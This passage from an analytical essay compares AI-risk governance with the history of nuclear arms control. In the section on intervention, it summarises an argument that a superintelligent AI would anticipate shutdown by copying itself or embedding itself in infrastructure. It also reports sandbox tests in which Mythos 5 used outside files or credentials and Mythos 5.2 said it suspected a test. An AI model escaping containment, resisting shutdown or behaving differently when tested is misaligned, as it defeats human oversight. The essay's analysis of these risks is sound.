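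By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis of the listed findings by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. After he removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained. The ledger marked 217 of these as fixed, about 4 per cent of those Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed, and had not yet reported the other 193.

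That figure is too pessimistic. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's separate dashboard counts 629 flaws as "patched upstream". This count includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, and it puts the share at about 12 per cent. More than half of the unfixed reports had appeared in the ledger only since early September, so many maintainers may have had little time to deal with them.

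The trend is still worrying. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 15 more flaws were marked as fixed between early September and early November. The dashboard again gives a better picture, with 208 more patched flaws in about two months, up from the 421 given for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). But Anthropic's reports to maintainers rose by nearly 2,800 over the same period, or about 13 for every new fix. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear the existing backlog, even if no new reports arrived, while open models may catch up in less than seven months.

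Many of the reports may not need a fix. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of the findings and judged 94.2 per cent to be valid, but Cornelißen points out that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 34 reports from Anthropic, of which 19 did not describe a vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still to be assessed. Claude also overstates how serious the flaws are. Garrity found that it rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, whereas maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Even if half of the backlog needed no repair, clearing the rest would take nearly two years at the autumn's pace, and maintainers would still have to read the useless reports.

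Human attention seems to be the main constraint. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws with its open-source scanner but had checked only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which moved some of the checking to people who were already busy. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller project of this kind, checks every finding before reporting it. He says maintainers have made fixes in response to 80 per cent of his 120 reports. Cornelißen and VulnCheck both have an interest in the comparison because of their work, but the result makes sense because maintainers can act faster on a report that comes with proof.

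Large companies seem to be coping better. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The public ledger omits flaws that such companies fix in their own products, so it probably understates the benefits of Glasswing. VulnCheck knew of only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic that attackers had exploited.

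This evidence suggests that resilience against AI hacking is possible but uneven. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but repairs still depend on people who know the software, and many open-source projects have few such people. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that governments should pay for more maintainers. This would cost much less than policing every powerful model, but governments would have to do it soon.

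### Surviving the first failure

Resilience also runs into Bostrom's objection to trial and error, which works only if people survive the first failure. A company can restore its files from a backup after an attack, but if superintelligence poses an existential threat, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, argue. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.)

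Resilience, the last of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers, lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. That chance is already tiny for most hacking, but it might be close to 1 for a hostile superintelligence, and stores of food or spare power stations would do little to lower it.

Sienicki and Sienicki consider a disaster recoverable if people survive, keep or can rebuild enough of civilisation, and still have a real say in their future. They write that humanity could also lose that say gradually, if institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody can take them back. Backups and emergency plans offer little protection against this. The stronger democratic institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor want might offer more.

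Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that a single failure could be decisive. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with people keeping control of important systems and learning from many smaller accidents. They also doubt that greater intelligence alone would give a machine overwhelming power. Resilience has time to improve if they are right, but a society that relied on it might have no chance to change course if they are wrong about superintelligence. Their argument therefore supports relying on resilience against today's hacking tools much more convincingly than it supports letting anyone build superintelligence.

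### Intervening after superintelligence exists

Some critics of existential-risk arguments expect people to have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. People could decide not to build superintelligence. If they did build it, they could still control its electricity and chips, stop short of automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans would not notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. (He has since expressed more concern about AI, mainly about its misuse.)

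Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligent system would, by definition, greatly exceed people in planning, persuasion and hacking. It would probably find ways to get resources and access that nobody had given it. It would also predict an attempt to shut it down, and could prepare by keeping copies of itself elsewhere or becoming so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

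This reasoning is sound for a system that fits the definition, but it depends heavily on that definition. A system that was better than people at hacking but worse at physical tasks might still need human help for a long time, which would give people a chance to notice and stop it. The later checkpoints could therefore matter a good deal for systems between today's models and superintelligence. Relying on them would be risky, though, because nobody knows how long that intermediate stage would last.

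The remaining point to intervene is the decision whether to build superintelligence at all, which Swoboda and colleagues consider the most promising. But developers would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before they built it and then agree to stop, and no leading company joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

Recent tests show why AI dangers are difficult to recognise. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to say that it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its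 behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

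## Attempts to stop nuclear weapons before they were built or spread

In the summer of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. It had about nine, enough to destroy several cities but not civilisation. Diplomats at the new United Nations spent the second half of that year discussing how to prevent the existential danger still to come. Later efforts sought to stop the hydrogen bomb, which some of America's leading physicists advised their government not to develop, and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

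### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements could protect anyone from the bigger bombs that an arms race would produce. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, much closer to Bush and Conant's prediction.

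Their thinking shaped the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), which a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department produced with a board of technical advisers led by David Lilienthal. The advisers started from the problem that a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant has to guess what its owners intend. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts that the board opposed relying on inspection and wanted an international body to own and run all dangerous activities, leaving states only the safe ones. Any dangerous plant under national ownership would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

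The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives in full. He kept the earlier idea of an international authority that would control uranium from the mine onwards and spread its plants around the world. Baruch estimated that a state that seized the plants on its own territory might make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore added penalties, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once an adequate system of control was working.

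Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the opposite order. His proposed treaty would have states outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. In July he told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported.

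Each side's plan required the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have let foreigners survey its uranium and run its plants while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own. The Americans would still have known how to build more, so the Soviet offer was less one-sided than it looked, but that knowledge would have been little help against a rival with a secret stockpile.

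Baruch proposed introducing control in stages, so in principle the two sides could have exchanged some bombs for some access and then repeated the trade, but they never agreed on the stages. The United Nations commission sided with the Americans, arguing that a ban without controls could not protect the states that obeyed it. (The Wilson Center has published a copy of the commission's conclusions that Gromyko sent to Moscow.) According to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate told the Security Council that the plan would secure an American monopoly, which he called an illusion because no country could keep one indefinitely.

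Documents from Stalin's files show that Soviet leaders softened their position slightly. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* adds that the commission adopted Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto kept the proposals from going further, and they had failed by early 1947, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

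A better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and that he expected Truman to keep his too. Gromyko was an interested party, but the crash programme supports his recollection. The Americans were bringing their soldiers home from Europe and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army. Sears blames the unsettled balance of power for the plan's failure. The plan was preventive for every country except the United States, which already had the bomb, and that exception was enough to make the others doubt it.

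### The hydrogen bomb

Nobody had a hydrogen bomb in 1949, so the debate over whether to develop one is the closest nuclear parallel to a halt on superintelligence. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, and its explosive power has practical limits. A hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like.

After the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to urgently pursue the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October. Its members expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years, but they unanimously advised against such an effort.

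The members disagreed about how firm the refusal should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex holding that the United States should never produce the Super. They hoped to set an example and limit how destructive war could become. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet answer.

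Fermi and Rabi also explained why a pledge might work without inspectors. A country could not get far without testing the weapon, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. If someone broke the pledge, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs. The pledge avoided the dispute that had defeated the Baruch Plan, since nobody would have to destroy a weapon or open a mine to inspectors, but it left secret research unchecked until a test.

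Oppenheimer softened the majority's position when a government board examined his loyalty in 1954, testifying that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". He also had to concede that the annex opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

The committee was not against nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, it told the commission that it was not satisfied with how much bomb material was being produced. If the government had followed all of this advice, the United States would have had no hydrogen bombs but a growing stock of atomic bombs. A large enough war fought with atomic bombs might also cause a nuclear winter, so the advice could have prevented the worst weapon and still left the existential danger in place.

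On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one first. The design then under study turned out to be unworkable. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked, and by 1952 the United States was ready to test it.

That spring Vannevar Bush tried to stop the test. He belonged to a State Department panel on disarmament, again chaired by Oppenheimer, which wanted the government to postpone the test and explore an agreement with Moscow not to test such devices. Fermi and Rabi had made a similar argument, but now the test was only months away. Bush also objected to testing just before a presidential election, because the next president would have to deal with the result. In October, Truman's advisers rejected a postponement. The test, code-named Mike, took place on 1 November 1952, three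 days before the election, and was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Historians and participants still disagree about whether this was a real opportunity. McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary and later President Kennedy's national security adviser, called it a missed chance in a 1982 essay. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited safely. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb comparable to Mike until November 1955. York reasoned that if the Americans had held back until they detected a Soviet test, they could have caught up before the Soviet bomb upset the balance, and that they had far more atomic bombs than the Soviets in the meantime.

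Barton Bernstein, who studied the 1952 proposal in *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), thought an agreement was unlikely. Evidence from the Soviet side has mostly strengthened the doubts. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and in August 1953 they tested a smaller thermonuclear device of their own design. Andrei Sakharov, who helped invent it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

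York makes a good case that waiting would have done the United States little harm, but Sakharov gives strong reason to think it would not have stopped the hydrogen bomb from being built, at least while Stalin lived. Stalin died four months after the Mike test, and nobody can know how his successors would have responded to an offer that was still open. Given what was at stake, a low-risk attempt might have been worth making even though it was unlikely to succeed.

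### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the 1960s it was too late to prevent nuclear arsenals, so governments tried to limit how many countries had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations (see the next section).

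The treaty allows countries to own enrichment plants, where the centrifuges that make fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb. Acheson's advisers had tried to avoid this problem. The treaty relies on inspection, which they had thought inadequate.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work much like auditors. A government declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors compare its records with what they can weigh and measure. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The agency calls an unbroken record of the material "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, inspectors have to try to reconstruct what happened in the gap, which may not be possible.

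Inspectors visit more often when a country could turn its nuclear material into a bomb more quickly. They should check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The U.N. nuclear agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, as its measure for one bomb. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains that much, so the 440.9 kilograms that Iran had in June 2025 would be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment.

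Inspection works by making it likely that others will discover a bomb programme in time to respond. It does not physically stop a government from building a bomb, and it can fail if the government hides a separate programme, as Iraq did in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a government has not declared. States can choose whether to accept it.

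In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built a few bombs but dismantled them before it joined.

The gap between the 20 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and the nine that exist today may overstate the success of prevention efforts. Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful", and he had reason to stress the worst case because he wanted people to act. Many of the countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. If 100 countries sign a treaty and 95 of them had no interest in the weapon, the treaty can have stopped at most five.

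The treaty also took effect alongside American alliances, export controls and threats of sanctions, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs. South Korea, for example, explored building a bomb in the early 1970s. It then ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up a plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, both under heavy pressure from the United States, which defended it against North Korea. The treaty may have mattered mainly because it gave the United States a specific commitment to demand.

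Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) compares members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty with non-members, adjusting for how inclined each country was to join, and finds that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the right comparison for isolating the treaty's effect, but nobody can observe a government's inclinations directly, and few countries have sought a bomb. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, perhaps a good deal, but not all of it, for there being fewer nuclear states today than Kennedy warned there could be.

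Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. In spring 2026, diplomats from 130 states negotiated for four weeks in New York and failed to agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

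By then negotiators had cut much of its substance. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the cuts included an expression of concern about North Korea's weapons and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail, and the last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime". That may be too gloomy, because members' obligations do not depend on a final document and no new country acquired the bomb after the failures of 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional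 dispute caused the deadlock each time, and thinks the conferences should not focus on such disputes. But the 2026 dispute was about whether a member was keeping its central promise, and what other states may do if they believe it is not.

### Force against a bomb that nobody has built

Governments that lose faith in inspection have sometimes bombed other countries' nuclear sites. An attack can destroy buildings and machines and kill the people who run them, but it leaves much of the country's knowledge in place. It may also persuade the attacked government that it needs a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 20 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance of a new arsenal is then 16 per cent. An attack that halved the chance of success but doubled the chance of the decision would leave that figure unchanged.

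Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor may have backfired. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money than before, though the programme had to take a slower technical route. War and inspectors ended it ten years later. Attacks do not always backfire, since Syria did not visibly rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

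Iran is the largest test so far. The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged its three known enrichment plants, but much of its most highly enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that appears to have survived, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). Iran's agreement with the IAEA requires it to submit a special report on its nuclear material after such an event, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025), but Iran did not submit one. In February 2026 it told the agency that the attacks had made normal inspections legally untenable.

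The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February. In June, Washington and Tehran agreed on a memorandum to end the fighting, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Dilution would have removed the most dangerous material without further bombing. But the United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and later turned to economic pressure, according to *US waiting for Iran's next move on ending war* by the Russian state agency TASS. An American naval blockade continues.

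On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any sanctions, so the long-disputed veto still limits enforcement. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* adds that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent remain at one site, which by the agency's yardstick is enough for more than four bombs.

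Iran would need a working enrichment plant to bring this uranium to weapons grade. It told the IAEA about a fourth plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the day the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and still do not know its exact location or condition, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*.

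Fakti.bg's *Trump Awaits Steps from Iran to End the War* reports that on 5 December President Trump defended the war as necessary to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Iran denies developing one. Nobody has shown that Iran has built a bomb, and the loss of three plants must have made it harder to produce one quickly. It is much less clear whether the attacks have made an Iranian bomb less likely in the long run, because they left inspectors unable to find a uranium stockpile they could previously measure. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Trump has also said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel has a new government, but strikes cannot reliably destroy uranium if its location is unknown.

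Iran may also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* explains that a member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In October Iran was also considering a Russian offer to take its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would do more to prevent a bomb than striking empty tunnels. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that by November members of parliament had drafted withdrawal bills and were waiting for the country's leaders to decide.

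## Nuclear disarmament as the removal of an existing danger

Even if no other country acquired nuclear weapons, the nine that have them would still hold more than 12,000 warheads. Only abolition, the destruction of all these warheads, would eliminate that danger. Most of the measures governments have agreed on mitigate it, for instance by capping the number of warheads or keeping missiles at lower alert so that leaders have longer to check a warning. Another example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

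A treaty can eliminate a type of weapon yet only reduce the danger. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated an entire class of American and Soviet missiles, but it let both sides remove and keep the warheads. A year earlier, at Reykjavik, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over Reagan's plans for missile defence, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

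### Fewer warheads, but still thousands

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. By January 2026 the total had fallen by more than four-fifths, to 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Of these, 2,442 are retired, but the number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on missiles kept at high alert.

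The table gives SIPRI's (2026) estimates of usable warheads. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with bombers, and the rest are in storage.

| Country | Usable, January 2025 | Usable, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 |
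| India | 180 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | – |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | – |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | – |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 | 4,012 |

Part of Russia's increase reflects better information rather than new warheads. The world total still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. Their retired stocks shrank by about 265 warheads in 2025. At that pace the stocks would run out in about nine years, and the total could then fall only if governments gave up warheads they now keep for use. SIPRI expects the total to start rising before then, because dismantlement is slowing and countries are deploying new weapons faster (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

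The fall in warhead numbers since 1986 may also have done less for humanity's safety than it seems. India and Pakistan have only 360 warheads between them. If the more pessimistic estimates of the famine after a war between them are right, the existential danger would remain even if Russia and the United States both cut their arsenals to the size of China's.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By the end of 1989 it had six finished bombs of a simple design and parts for a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. Workers took the bombs apart, melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the state's atomic energy corporation, while officials destroyed most of the technical documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but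 de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

No outsider had watched the dismantlement, so IAEA inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened. *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995), by agency officials Adolf von Baeckmann, Garry Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, describes their work. The inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much uranium it had produced, and compared this with what South Africa had declared. The figures did not match at first, but after further analysis the inspectors judged them consistent. They also watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable.

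South Africa eliminated its nuclear weapons and has remained without them for more than 30 years, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. It had no nuclear-armed neighbour, the war in Angola that had alarmed its government was winding down, and the white minority was about to give up power. Its six bombs also left far fewer records to check than an arsenal of several thousand would. South Africa kept the uranium, under inspection, so it still had the material for new weapons.

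### How to remove a warhead

A larger power would start by declaring how many warheads it has, where they are, and how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has ever produced. Governments are becoming less willing to do this. Britain stopped publishing figures for its arsenal in 2021, and France followed in March 2026.

Next, crews take the warheads off missiles and bombers and move them to storage. This makes a surprise attack harder, but crews can put the warheads back within days or months, depending on the weapon.

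Dismantlement takes longer to undo. At the Pantex plant in Texas, technicians separate a warhead's conventional explosives from its plutonium core, known as the pit. The United States stores most of these pits whole and could use them in new warheads.

The plutonium and uranium therefore need disposal too. Uranium is easier to dispose of, because engineers can dilute it with ordinary uranium until it is useful only as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to American power stations. Engineers cannot dilute plutonium this way, because nearly any mixture of its isotopes can make a bomb. Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to dispose of 34 tonnes each, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and left it in 2025.

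Inspectors would have to check every stage of disarmament, and no treaty has yet had them follow a warhead from the missile to its destruction. One obstacle is that they must confirm an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed sending neutrons through the object into detectors that the owner had already loaded with the reverse of the expected image. A real warhead would fill in the rest and leave a uniform reading, which reveals nothing about the design, while a fake would leave a visible pattern.

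The hardest step is checking that a country's original declaration was complete. Inspectors can count what a government shows them, but a hidden warhead is hard to detect because it is small and gives off little radiation. Inspectors would have to compare the declared stock with everything the country ever produced, and even records kept honestly have gaps. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported a discrepancy of 2.8 tonnes in its plutonium accounts, mostly because of measurement errors and material stuck in pipes and equipment. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so the discrepancy alone would be enough for 350. Inspectors can also use traces in an old reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium it made, but this method has a margin of error of a few per cent.

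Missing 50 warheads in a count matters little while the United States has 3,700 usable ones, but if every other country had none, a country that had hidden 50 could threaten the whole world.

### After New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit their arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those for long-range missiles and bombers, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). (SIPRI's figures for deployed warheads are higher because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and left out short-range weapons.)

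This was a mitigating measure. Neither side had to destroy any warheads, and both could store those above the limit. The United States now has 1,930 usable warheads in storage and Russia has about 2,600.

New START had stopped working properly well before it expired. The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, and in September 2025 he offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ran out. Trump at first called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time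 since 1972.

No sudden build-up followed the expiry of New START. On the day it expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contacts. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. But each side is now less able to tell whether the other is complying. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster.

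The Trump administration wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China has long said that the two powers with larger arsenals must cut theirs first. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, also proposed a way for the three to communicate in a crisis. This could be valuable, but it would not reduce the number of warheads.

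Lavrov has since become more doubtful about the old agreements as well. On 5 December he said that reviving them would hardly be useful, because Russia also has to consider the British and French arsenals and France's plan to extend nuclear protection to other European countries (Kommersant, *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*, 2026). A successor to New START may therefore have to satisfy five governments instead of two.

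### The prohibition treaty and its first review

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect on 22 January 2021. Unlike New START, it aims to eliminate nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons before joining and then let an international authority verify that they are gone, or it can join while still armed, take its weapons out of service at once and destroy them on an agreed schedule. In 2022 the members set a limit of ten years for destroying the weapons under the second option, with a possible extension of up to five. A country that hosts another country's warheads, as Italy does, would have 90 days to have them removed.

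The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) does not name an authority to verify disarmament, so its members have to designate one. At the Review Conference this autumn, delegates were still stressing the need for a verification mechanism, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The gap has had no practical effect so far, because no nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty has 75 members, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it.

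The conference, the treaty's first, met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South Africa presiding. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and 46 countries attended as observers. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the members agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund for victims. They also called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control as artificial intelligence enters command systems.

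Agreement came more easily than at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's conference in the spring, partly because the countries that would have to disarm were absent. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced them despite their absence. She pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that expands compensation for test victims. These measures address past harm but don't affect any existing warheads.

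Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as the 1997 ban did for landmines, even among countries that never joined it. They do not expect it to disarm any country directly. The stigma may take generations to develop, if it develops at all, because governments depend on nuclear weapons far more than they ever did on mines.

### How a yearly risk adds up

Slow progress is dangerous because even a small yearly risk adds up, as in the earlier example of a century at 1 per cent a year. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* in each year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to 50 years, with the same illustrative starting risk. That period is realistic, since the United States expects to keep its present land-based missiles until at least 2050.

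| What happens | Chance of nuclear war within 50 years |
|---|---|
| The yearly risk stays at 1% | 39% |
| Mitigating measures halve it at once | 22% |
| Governments remove all weapons after ten years and nobody rebuilds them | 10% |
| The same, but with a 0.1% yearly risk after removal | 13% |
| Mitigating measures cut the yearly risk by a tenth every year | 9% |

Halving the risk helps more than removal in the first few years, but the risk keeps adding up for as long as the weapons exist. Mitigation can match removal only if it keeps improving, as in the last row. Governments would have to reduce the risk a little further every year, which they have not done since 2020.

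These figures depend on the assumption that the risk is the same every year, regardless of what happened the year before, whereas real risk rises in a crisis and falls afterwards. They also depend on the assumption that disarmament does not itself make the first ten years more dangerous. The percentages cover any nuclear war, whether it involves two warheads or two thousand, so they are not chances of extinction.

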